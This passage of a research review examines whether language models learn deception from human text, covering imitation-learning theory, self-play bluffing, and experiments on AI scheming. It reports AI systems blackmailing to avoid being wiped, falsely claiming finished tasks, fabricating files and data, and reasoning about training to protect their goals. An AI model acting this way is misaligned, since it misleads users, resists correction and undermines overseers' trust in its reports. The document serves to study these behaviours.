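The square appears because a mistake can affect every step after it. A careful driver's recordings contain no examples of a car halfway off the road. If a program that learns from them drifts slightly to one side, it reaches a situation the recordings don't cover, so it may drift further. The first mistake could occur at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and it can spoil up to T of the steps that follow.

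In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell cite Matti Kääriäinen's 2006 analysis of a program that predicts a sequence one item at a time. The table applies the formula they quote to an error rate of 1%.

| Length of sequence | Expected mistakes when the program always sees the correct previous item | Expected mistakes when it sees its own previous output |
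|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 |
| 500 | 5 | 226 |

These are bad cases, and in many tasks mistakes do less damage. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T if the expert can recover soon after a mistake and the learner has practised in the situations that its own mistakes produce. To provide that practice, they propose letting the learner act, asking the expert what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and training the learner on the answers.

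Pretraining has no such step, because nobody can ask the deceivers described in the text how to recover from a mistake the model made. Deception may also fail the first condition, since one exposed lie can end it. Accounts of people who came under suspicion and recovered are therefore especially useful to an imitator, because they show what an expert does after things go wrong.

More recent work shows that the square is avoidable. According to Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, the number of demonstrations a learner needs does not have to grow with the length of the task at all. Their result applies to the logarithmic loss, the quantity L that language models minimise in pretraining. It also requires that:

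- the model is able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly;
- the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do;
- the total payoff for the task stays within a fixed range, however long the task is.

In tests of the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert. Simpler experiments on generating text mostly gave the same result.

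If a concealment either holds or fails, its total reward has the same range however long it lasts. In principle, then, a model might need no more examples to learn a deception of 500 statements than one of 10. But the theorem assumes that each example is a complete record of everything the expert saw and did. A corpus contains a great many complete records of short lies and hardly any of long ones, so long deceptions would be hard to learn because examples are scarce, rather than because the task is long.

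The condition that the model can represent the expert exactly is also doubtful. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, note that this condition can fail when the expert has information that the model lacks, or when the model is too small to represent something as complex as all the text on the internet. For example, a bookkeeper writing a false report knows what is in the bank statements, but a model reading only the report does not. A short context window can also keep information from the model.

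When the condition fails, errors can grow with length again. Rohatgi and colleagues measure error as the squared distance between two probability distributions over whole sequences. In the worst case, a model trained by next-token prediction has a larger error than the best available model, by a factor proportional to the sequence length. A different method could keep this factor constant but would take an impractical amount of computing.

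Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, narrowed the gap for a simple class of models. They found a practical algorithm whose factor grows only with the square root of H. They also proved, under a standard assumption about hard problems, that no practical algorithm that picks a model from the class can do better in general. Ignoring constants, the factor for a sequence of 500 steps would be about 22 instead of 500. These guarantees cover worst cases in models much simpler than ChatGPT, so they show how imitation can fail but not how often it does.

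### Predicting a liar can take more skill than lying

The case for a limit seems to assume that a model trained on people's words can at best equal those people. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, disputes this with an example from arithmetic. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer can easily produce a line by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A model that predicts the line from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, which is much harder. Similarly, a person may spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict word by word.

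The same is true of lies. The bookkeeper knows about the theft that the false report is meant to hide. To predict the report as well as possible, a model would have to infer the theft, what the employer already suspects, and which explanation this bookkeeper would choose.

The model would also have to predict the bookkeeper's slips. Yudkowsky points out that predicting errors is different from being prone to them; an actor can play a forgetful character without being forgetful. A model that can predict where a liar will contradict an earlier statement has much of the information needed to avoid the contradiction, if later training rewarded doing so.

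This argument is about what training rewards, and a model may not learn all of it. Yudkowsky accepts that GPT models will not learn to factor products of large primes. Commenters on the essay similarly objected that a task's difficulty does not determine how a model trained on it will think.

The reward for understanding a liar is also uneven, because L falls only when the understanding improves a prediction. In a detective story, a model that has worked out who is lying can better predict the confession, provided the lie and the confession both fall within its context window. If a fake hotel review reads just like an honest one, knowing that it is fake would hardly change the model's predictions, so the reward for spotting the lie may be close to zero.

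Yudkowsky's reply therefore works best for accounts of deception, where the hidden facts eventually appear in the text. It is much weaker for concealments that never come to light, which the corpus lacks.

### Short skills and honest work

Another reply to the case for a limit is that long deceptions consist mostly of short acts. Hiding a theft for a year may take a few hundred invoices, answers and silences. A corpus has examples of most of these, so perhaps a model only has to combine them in sequence.

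The running-total experiment is a warning against this, because models that could do every step still failed at the whole task. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long chains of reasoning, describes the same pattern. Larger models make fewer mistakes per step, but the mistakes still accumulate, and performance becomes stable only when the task is broken into parts.

But these failures have not been permanent. In 2025, GPT-5, the best model that Sinha and colleagues tested, could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. By their formula, that is about one error in 10,000 steps. The improvement came from reasoning in writing and reinforcement learning, so a model can become reliable over many steps without being trained on long deceptions.

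Imitating honest work may supply much of the planning and memory that a long deception requires. Programmers keep thousands of files consistent with one another, and novelists keep track of what each character knows. The wartime committee that ran Britain's double agents relied on weekly meetings and thorough filing, as many other government offices did. Text about honest work is far more common than text about double agents.

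The transfer is incomplete because two truthful accounts of the same evening tend to agree simply by describing what happened, while a liar has to remember the earlier account or work from a fixed version. The risk of contradiction also grows faster than the number of statements, since each new statement could conflict with any earlier one. Ten statements form 45 pairs, and 500 form 124,750. Most pairs concern unrelated matters, so the risk grows more slowly than the number of pairs.

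A liar may also face someone who is looking for contradictions, which is rare in ordinary work. Novels and code give good practice in keeping invented things consistent, and lawsuits and computer security involve real opponents. Honest text therefore probably teaches a model much about consistency and planning, but it seems less likely to teach how a particular suspicious person will react to a particular lie.

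### Reusing human deceit or arriving at it independently

If a model learns the skills needed for deceit in pretraining, later training could combine them. Dearnaley expects this in *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, and gives the example of human raters who score subtly flattering answers slightly higher. A base model has already learned about flattery, candour, honesty and deceit, and has probably learned that flattery and deceit often go together. Reinforcement learning could then produce a character who only pretends to be honest. That would take a small change to the model's existing behaviour, rather than the large one needed to invent deceit from nothing.

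Researchers could test this view. If it is right, some parts of a base model's network should be active when it writes a liar's lines and inactive when it writes an honest person's. If post-training is making the model deceitful, those parts should become more active. Dearnaley proposes checking them repeatedly during post-training and abandoning the run if their activity rises. A model that developed deceit from scratch might escape this check, but Dearnaley expects that process to be slow and clumsy, and so easier to notice.

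Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that an AI system needs human examples of deception to learn to deceive. Soares argues that facts about the world make deception useful, and that a system good at finding and using such facts will tend to discover that deception is useful.

Soares illustrates this with an invented story about an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to avoid any thought of deceiving them. The system notices that long instructions lead to delays. The delays happen because people are reading the instructions, but its training stops it from thinking about that. It then tries general methods that have worked on other problems, such as restating a problem in abstract terms, and arrives at a plan that happens to avoid careful review. No single step looks deceptive. Soares calls the story's details unlikely,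 but his general point is that developers cannot train away such methods without also making the system much less capable.

If deception requires a purpose, it is debatable whether the system in the story deceives anyone, because it avoids scrutiny without aiming to give the reviewers a false belief. The reviewers would still miss what they were supposed to check.

The corpus matters more on Dearnaley's view than on Soares's. If Dearnaley is right, a shortage of long concealments in human text should limit what later training can easily build. Soares's view implies that even a corpus with no lies would offer little protection once a system became good enough at solving problems.

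Reinforcement learning provides relatively little information, which favours reusing existing skills over building complicated new ones. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so 100,000 scored attempts carry at most 12.5 kilobytes, the size of about 2,000 words of plain text. This counts only weakly against Soares, because the system he imagines also reuses what it has already learned, though the skills it reuses are honest ones.

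Both arguments could be right about different systems, because copying a human liar would help a model that plans badly more than one that plans well. Neither argument includes a measurement of how well current models plan.

### Bluffing learned without human examples

A poker program learned to mislead opponents without any human text. A tiny version of the game shows how this is possible. Two players each put one chip in the pot. The first player holds either a King or a Jack, with equal probability, and the second always holds a Queen. The first player may bet one more chip. The second must then fold and lose the pot, or match the bet and compare cards. If the first player doesn't bet, the players compare cards at once. The higher card wins.

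The first player should always bet with a King. The question is how often to bluff by betting with a Jack:

| First player bluffs with | Second player's best response to a bet | First player's average gain per hand |
|---|---|---|
| No Jacks | Always fold | 0 |
| One Jack in three | Folding and matching are equally good | One third of a chip |
| Every Jack | Always match | 0 |

A program can discover the middle row by playing against a copy of itself. When the copy folds too often, bluffs earn more, so the program bluffs more. Once the program bluffs too often, the copy does better by matching its bets, and bluffs start to lose money. The program can learn the right amount of bluffing from the rules and the scores, without anyone explaining what a bluff is.

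Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) describes Pluribus, a program that learned the full six-player game of no-limit Texas hold'em by playing against copies of itself. It began by playing at random and used no records of human games. After each simulated hand, it went back over one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse the alternatives would have done. It kept a running total of these differences for each action and chose actions with higher totals more often. The main training took eight days on a single server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

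Pluribus then played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time. Facebook AI (2019), which developed it with Carnegie Mellon University, reports that it won by a margin that professionals consider decisive. Brown said Pluribus's strategy was very different from the way people play, and its bets and bluffs were larger than most humans would make (WJCT, *Bet On The Bot*). Self-play therefore produced a style of bluffing that Pluribus probably would not have learned from records of human games.

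Pluribus can bluff without representing the bluff as a lie. Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* quotes Brown explaining that the program tries to be unpredictable, because opponents would fold if it bet only with good hands. To stay unpredictable, it works out how it would play every hand it could be holding before it plays the one it has. This serves much the same purpose as modelling what a listener believes, but only in a general way, because Pluribus does not adapt to individual opponents. It plays the same way against a trusting player as against a suspicious one.

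The method depends on conditions that long deceptions rarely meet. Poker has fixed rules and a clear score, a hand is over in minutes, and a computer can replay the same decision with a different choice, which nobody can do with ten years of an embezzler's life. Poker players also have little chance to talk. Facebook AI accepts that the approach may not work in every setting with several participants.

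*Deal or No Deal?* (2017) trained models to negotiate in English. Some only imitated human negotiators, while others were also rewarded for getting a good deal. In many conversations the models pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them, then gave it up as if making a concession. People use the same trick, so the models could have learned it through imitation or reward.

In conversations with people, the strongest goal-driven model bargained for 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for the model that only imitated. The goal-driven models often repeated the same demand in different words. This worked well against the imitation model they had practiced with, but people more often walked away, even though they scored nothing without a deal.

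Reinforcement learning can show a model how others react to its own lies, which text does not, but what the model learns depends on who reacts. Tricks that work on a simulated partner or a careless grader may fail on an alert person. The length of each practice episode also matters, because a score given after an hour cannot reward a model for keeping a secret for a year.

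## What experiments with language models show

The most direct way to find out whether models learn deceit from text is to change the training text, train a new model on it and compare its behaviour with the original's. Researchers have done this with text about AI systems, though apparently not with accounts of human deception. Most other experiments test finished models, so they can show how readily or how well a model deceives, but not where it learned to deceive.

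### Training on different stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI affects how models behave. They trained four models on about 550 billion tokens each. The models each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is small by current standards.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining text. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Language models wrote these documents in forms such as research papers, news articles and science fiction.

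The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation an AI faces and offering two courses of action. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or appear to meet it while being loyal to the AI's own values. The second choice is "misaligned", meaning it serves aims the developers do not want. Other questions concern flattery, power-seeking and deliberately poor performance, so the test measures more than deceit.

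The extra documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers generated none for the other 1,503, so they could test whether any effect extended to questions the documents didn't cover.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions (%) | Misaligned choices, held-out questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
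| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

Random guessing would produce the misaligned choice half the time, so the first and third models performed close to chance on the matched questions. The extra stories of misaligned AI had a small effect on those questions and none on the held-out questions, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains plenty of such stories. The stories of aligned AI had a far larger effect, including in situations that none of the added documents were written to match.

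Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They then instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless and repeated the matched questions. The effect of pretraining had lasted, as the model trained on ordinary text made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with added stories of aligned AI.

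The model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, removing every account of deception from a corpus might not produce the most honest assistant.

Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so a model's disposition may depend less on a genre's share of the whole corpus than on the text used late in training.

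### Tracing blackmail to pretraining

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found that models from several developers sometimes used blackmail in fictional tests. In one test, a model working for a company learned from emails that an employee planned to wipe it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for Claude's blackmail in tests. Training meant to make Claude harmless might have encouraged it by accident, training for other abilities might have done so, or safety training might have left a gap that Claude filled with what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in dramatic stories. The paper concludes that the third was largely responsible. Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of chat, while the tests let the model act through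 tools such as email.

They offer three pieces of evidence:

- **The AI's name.** In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.
- **New stories.** Training a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AI significantly reduced misconduct in the tests, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.
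- **Reinforcement learning.** Further training for harmlessness reduced misconduct even in a model that had not read the new documents, which counts against the idea that such training had caused it.

This evidence is indirect, because stories about good conduct might correct a bad habit whatever its cause. Kutasov and colleagues think science fiction is the most likely source, but confirming that would require training a model like Claude without it. Tice and colleagues' filtered model is the closest thing to such a test, but it was far smaller.

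More training text had a larger effect. Kutasov and colleagues combined fictional stories with documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. This combination cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In one of Anthropic's smaller models, the improvement from the documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

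About 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. This suggests that text containing a character's reasoning can change a model's behaviour more than text showing only what the character did. If the same is true of bad conduct, a novel narrated by a liar could affect a model more than a fake review.

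Both studies measure how readily a model misbehaves, not how well it deceives. Picking one of two options in a quiz takes no skill at deceiving, and blackmail requires revealing the threat to the victim. A model that makes few misaligned choices might still lie well if told to. Neither study varied the amount of text about human liars in the training data, so neither directly tests the claim about human deception.

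### Skill with a single statement

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and a language model, Llama 3.3, could make software misclassify written accounts. The software had been trained to tell true accounts of events in people's lives from invented ones, and was right 78% of the time. The people and the model were given accounts that the software had classified correctly and with high confidence. They had to rewrite an account so that its classification changed, without changing its meaning. Each had up to ten attempts and saw the software's classification after each one.

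| Task | People's success rate (%) | Llama 3.3's success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look true | 52.7 | 90.6 |
| Make a truth look like a lie | 52.2 | 4.2 |

Llama 3.3 also needed fewer attempts to reach its best result when disguising lies, averaging 2.4 compared with 4.2 for people. However, some of its success came from rewriting alone. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase the lies, without mentioning deception, 35% passed as true on the first attempt, and 54% did when they asked it to make the lies look true.

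People added signs of lying when they wanted to seem dishonest and removed them when they wanted to seem honest. Llama 3.3 could write text that seemed genuine, but it could not imitate a liar. It made much the same changes in both tasks, adding the kinds of detail associated with real memories and using fewer words about thinking.

One would expect this of a model trained on many lies that were not labeled as lies, since those imitate sincere writing. Pfründer and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that post-training for honesty treats deception as stating false facts. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it used a model that had already been post-trained.

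The 90.6% success rate is not a general measure of skill at lying. A person had already invented each lie, so the model only had to reword it. The audience was a single computer program, which could not ask questions and may be easier to fool than a suspicious person.

### Lying when nobody asks for a lie

A skilled liar also has to recognise when lying would help. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested 18 models in a one-round game. The model chose option A or B and then wrote a message to the other player, who had yet to choose. In the competitive version, one player scored if the choices matched and the other scored if they differed. A model that had picked A could gain by announcing B. The instructions did not mention deception.

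The researchers compared this game with versions in which there was less reason to lie. In one, every outcome was worth nothing. In another, the message came after the other player had chosen, so it could not affect the choice. Each model played each version 144 times.

Eleven of the 18 models misstated their choice significantly more often in the competitive game than in the one with no points at stake. Eleven also did so more often when the message could still influence the other player. Testing many differences produces some significant results by chance, and after Taylor and Bergen corrected for this, the effect of the points remained significant in only four models.

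The highest rates of lying were around 50%. Lying half the time is the best policy against a rational opponent, for the same reason that a poker player should bluff only some of the time. Taylor and Bergen think it would take much stronger evidence to show that the models were reasoning this way.

Models with higher scores on two reasoning tests tended to adjust their lying more to the situation, with several correlations between 0.5 and 0.6. In two pairs of related models, the one with extra reasoning training lied much more than the other in the competitive game. This suggests that some deceptive skill comes from general reasoning, as Soares argues, but the paired models probably differed in other ways too. The study also measured only whether the message contradicted the choice, not whether it fooled anyone.

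### Skill in longer games

*The Secret Agenda* placed models in a game about secret loyalties, much like Mafia. The researchers wrote a transcript of the first rounds and cast the model as one faction's hidden leader. In the sixth round, the other players demanded that the model reveal its loyalty. An honest answer would probably have lost it the game. All 38 models lied at least once, and so did all six that played a version in which the factions were snails and slugs.

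The result shows that lying in games is widespread among models, but it gives little idea of how often each one lies, because it counts any model that lied at least once. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lied in 10% of trials would have a 19% chance of lying at least once in 2 trials and a 96% chance in 30.

The test also required less deception than the game seems to require. The researchers had already written the history, so a model had to produce only one false sentence and never had to defend it in later rounds. The Mafia players on Mafiascum had to keep up a false identity for weeks. Lying is part of this kind of game, so a model that lies may be following the rules as it interprets them.

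Diplomacy allows a closer comparison with people because researchers have thousands of human games to study. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 negotiations from online games and had three fairly small models write the next reply. Another model then marked which of eight tactics each reply contained, including proposing moves, sharing information about other players, building rapport, apologising and offering reassurance.

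The three models used a considerably different mix of tactics from people. A model whose extra training had concentrated on mathematics and programming differed the most. All three expressed personal thoughts and reassured the other player less than people did. Reassurance would be especially useful to a player who plans to betray an ally.

Li and colleagues then trained the models on 18,420 human messages from stages of the game in which the sender had gained territory. This brought the models' tactics closer to people's, especially in building rapport, complimenting and apologising. The result is direct evidence that models can learn social tactics that deceivers rely on by imitating people. However, the gap between models and people in reassurance and personal thoughts largely remained, and the researchers did not measure whether the retrained models lied, were believed or won more games.

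### Work that takes many steps

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a longer series of tasks. One model played a consultant to a new company and worked through 14 linked tasks, from estimating the size of the market to planning the product's launch. A second model, playing the supervisor, commented on the work for each task and could send it back, allowing up to three attempts. The researchers also introduced problems, such as investors threatening to withdraw money or research data going missing. A third model then checked the whole record for deception.

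The researchers ran each of 11 models 20 times. The auditor found deception in 21% to 79% of exchanges, with Claude Sonnet 4 lowest and DeepSeek V3-0324 highest. Most of it was fabricated information rather than omission or evasion. In some runs, a small departure from the instructions grew into fabrication over several steps. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept citing documents incorrectly after repeated warnings, then said it had "internalized" the requirement while still making the same mistake.

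The more deceptive a consultant model was, the less the supervisor model tended to trust it. The supervisor scored its trust on a scale from −1 to 1, and DeepSeek V3-0324 ended below −0.75. Frequent deception was therefore not a sign of success, since a skilled deceiver would have kept the supervisor's trust. But the correlation does not prove that the supervisor detected the lies, because a model that fabricates data may also do poor work in other ways.

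These models are now old. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer ones on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping, payment and music apps. They added pressure to 477 versions of these tasks, for example by sending a notice that seemed to come from someone in authority, corrupting a file or limiting the number of searches. The models took 16 turns on average, with a limit of 60. An auditing model then checked what each model told the user against the record of what that model had seen and done.

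| Model | Released | Runs with a clear verdict | Deceptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 472 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 405 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 466 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 465 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 466 | 12.7 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | September 2026 | 465 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 414 | 15.0 |
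| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 468 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 459 | 24.8 |

All these models were trained on enormous amounts of human text, yet their deception rates range from zero to a quarter. Differences in post-training seem a more likely explanation than differences in how much human deception their training text contained, but the developers do not publish enough about their data to confirm this. The rate for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain because only seven of its runs counted as deceptive and 72 had no clear verdict.

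The typical deception was a false claim of success. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search allowance before deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. In another task, a user wanted to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One model said so, while another created a text file, gave it the label's name, sent it and reported success. The dishonest run got a higher score for completing the task, so using that score in reinforcement learning would reward the lie.

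Of the 414 deceptive runs that the auditor could classify, 83% involved a false statement and 17% involved leaving out something the model knew. Only two runs relied on evasive wording. This fits the earlier argument that text contains many examples of false statements and few of deceptive silence. But an auditor can also spot a false statement more easily than an omission, so the true share of omissions may be higher.

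Longer runs did not consistently contain more deception. When searches were limited, some models took many turns, apparently because they kept retrying, but still reported honestly. Deception depended less on how long a model worked than on how it dealt with the problem.

Neither test shows that a model can sustain a deception for long. The consultant had at most 42 exchanges with its supervisor. Most of the false reports in *AgentDecept* came near the end of a task, and nobody asked follow-up questions. No experiment described here requires a model to maintain one false story for months while someone keeps checking it, as a dishonest bookkeeper must.

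### Results that the amount of text does not explain

*LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) found that a Chinese model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, schemed more in languages that made up less of its training text. One language model held test conversations with it in six languages, and another scored its behaviour from 1 to 10 in five categories. The average score was about 2.1 in Chinese and English and 2.8, or 34% higher, in Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese and Vietnamese. If models learned to scheme simply from text about scheming, one might expect the opposite pattern.

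About half of this gap comes from one category, self-preservation, in which Chinese, English and Arabic had the lowest possible score and Vietnamese had 4.4. Scores for deceiving the user were only about 16% higher in the four languages with less text, and Spanish and English had the same score.

Truong and colleagues suggest that safety training, which developers do largely in English, may transfer less well to other languages. In their explanation, the model is similarly inclined to misbehave in every language, and post-training suppresses this best in the languages it covers most. The study does not rule out other causes. Translation may have changed the test scenarios, and the judging model may score some languages more harshly. Qwen's developers do not publish the share of each language in the corpus, so the researchers had to estimate which languages had the most text.

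The other result concerns a kind of deception with no close human equivalent. In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, sometimes reasons about how its conduct in training will shape later models. It seemed to be trying to protect goals it thought its developers wanted.

People sometimes pretend to have changed to satisfy those who judge them, as when a prisoner feigns remorse at a parole hearing. But the parole board cannot use the answers to alter the prisoner's values directly. Training uses a model's answers to do something like that, and no human deceiver has had to plan around it. Accounts of human lies could therefore supply only part of this reasoning.

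The model may not have invented the rest, however. Tice and colleagues point out that web text includes technical papers about scheming AI as well as fiction, so a model may have learned from researchers' descriptions of how an AI could behave strategically during training. Researchers could test this by looking for the same reasoning in a model trained without that literature, much as Tice and colleagues did for misaligned choices.

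### The comparison with ape language

Some researchers doubt that experiments like these show scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Excitement grew until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all his sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed them statistically. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest sequence, of 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange.

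Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming. Many studies rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions and describe models in terms of beliefs and intentions without testing simpler explanations. Some prompts also push a model towards the behaviour under study. In one, researchers told the model that it must achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered, then gave it information suggesting that its developers wanted something different.

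They object to the quality of the evidence for scheming but do not dismiss the possibility. They accept part of the theory behind it, writing that because people's schemes appear in the training data, it is reasonable to assume that models can copy and generalise them.

Better experiments have partly answered this criticism. Taylor and Bergen, who cite it in their study of one-round games, published their predictions in advance, included versions of the game in which lying could not help, and kept the person labelling the messages from knowing which version each came from. Tice and colleagues compared models that differed only in a known part of their training text.

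Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* partly defends the strongly worded prompts, which Apollo had used in its own tests. Apollo meant the prompts to show whether a model could recognise scheming as a useful strategy, and one clear case is enough to show that. But Apollo accepts that its tests don't separate a model's ability to scheme from its inclination to do so. If one model schemes in 70% of runs and another in 30%, the first may be more capable or only more willing.

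Apollo compared an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the released version. The released version schemed about half as often when the prompt gave it a goal without insisting on it, or gave it no goal at all. When the prompt did insist on the goal, the two versions did not differ significantly. One interpretation is that the later training made the model less willing to scheme without reducing its ability to do so.

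The criticism applies more strongly to the tests of many-step work. *AgentDecept* counts a report as deceptive if it misleads the user and the record contradicts it, whatever the model's aim. A model that falsely claims to have deleted emails may be trying to deceive the user, or it may be producing the kind of report that usually follows such a task. Only the first is deception under a definition that requires purpose. The published rates are therefore better evidence of how far users can rely on a model's reports than of how often the model tries to deceive them.

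### Deception that the tests miss

Experimenters keep a complete record of what a model saw and did, an advantage that fraud investigators lack. They can find lies that fooled the user, so their studies include some successful deceptions of the kind missing from records of human fraud.

These experiments still miss any deception that the auditor does not notice. Xu and colleagues compared an auditor that saw only the step after each new problem with one that saw the whole history, and the second found 7.1% more cases. The second auditor may also have missed some, so this is only a lower bound on what the first missed, as with the closer scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients.

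If the auditor had missed nothing, finding no deception in 472 runs would suggest, with 95% confidence, that Claude Opus 5's true rate of deception in such tasks was below about 0.6%. That estimate does not cover the model's behaviour outside the test. Apollo expects capable models to recognise tests more and more often, which would make good behaviour during tests less informative.

Separate stealth evaluations test whether a model could act without its overseers noticing. But researchers can count only the concealment they detect, in models as in people, so a model whose deceptions nobody could detect would score the same as an honest one.
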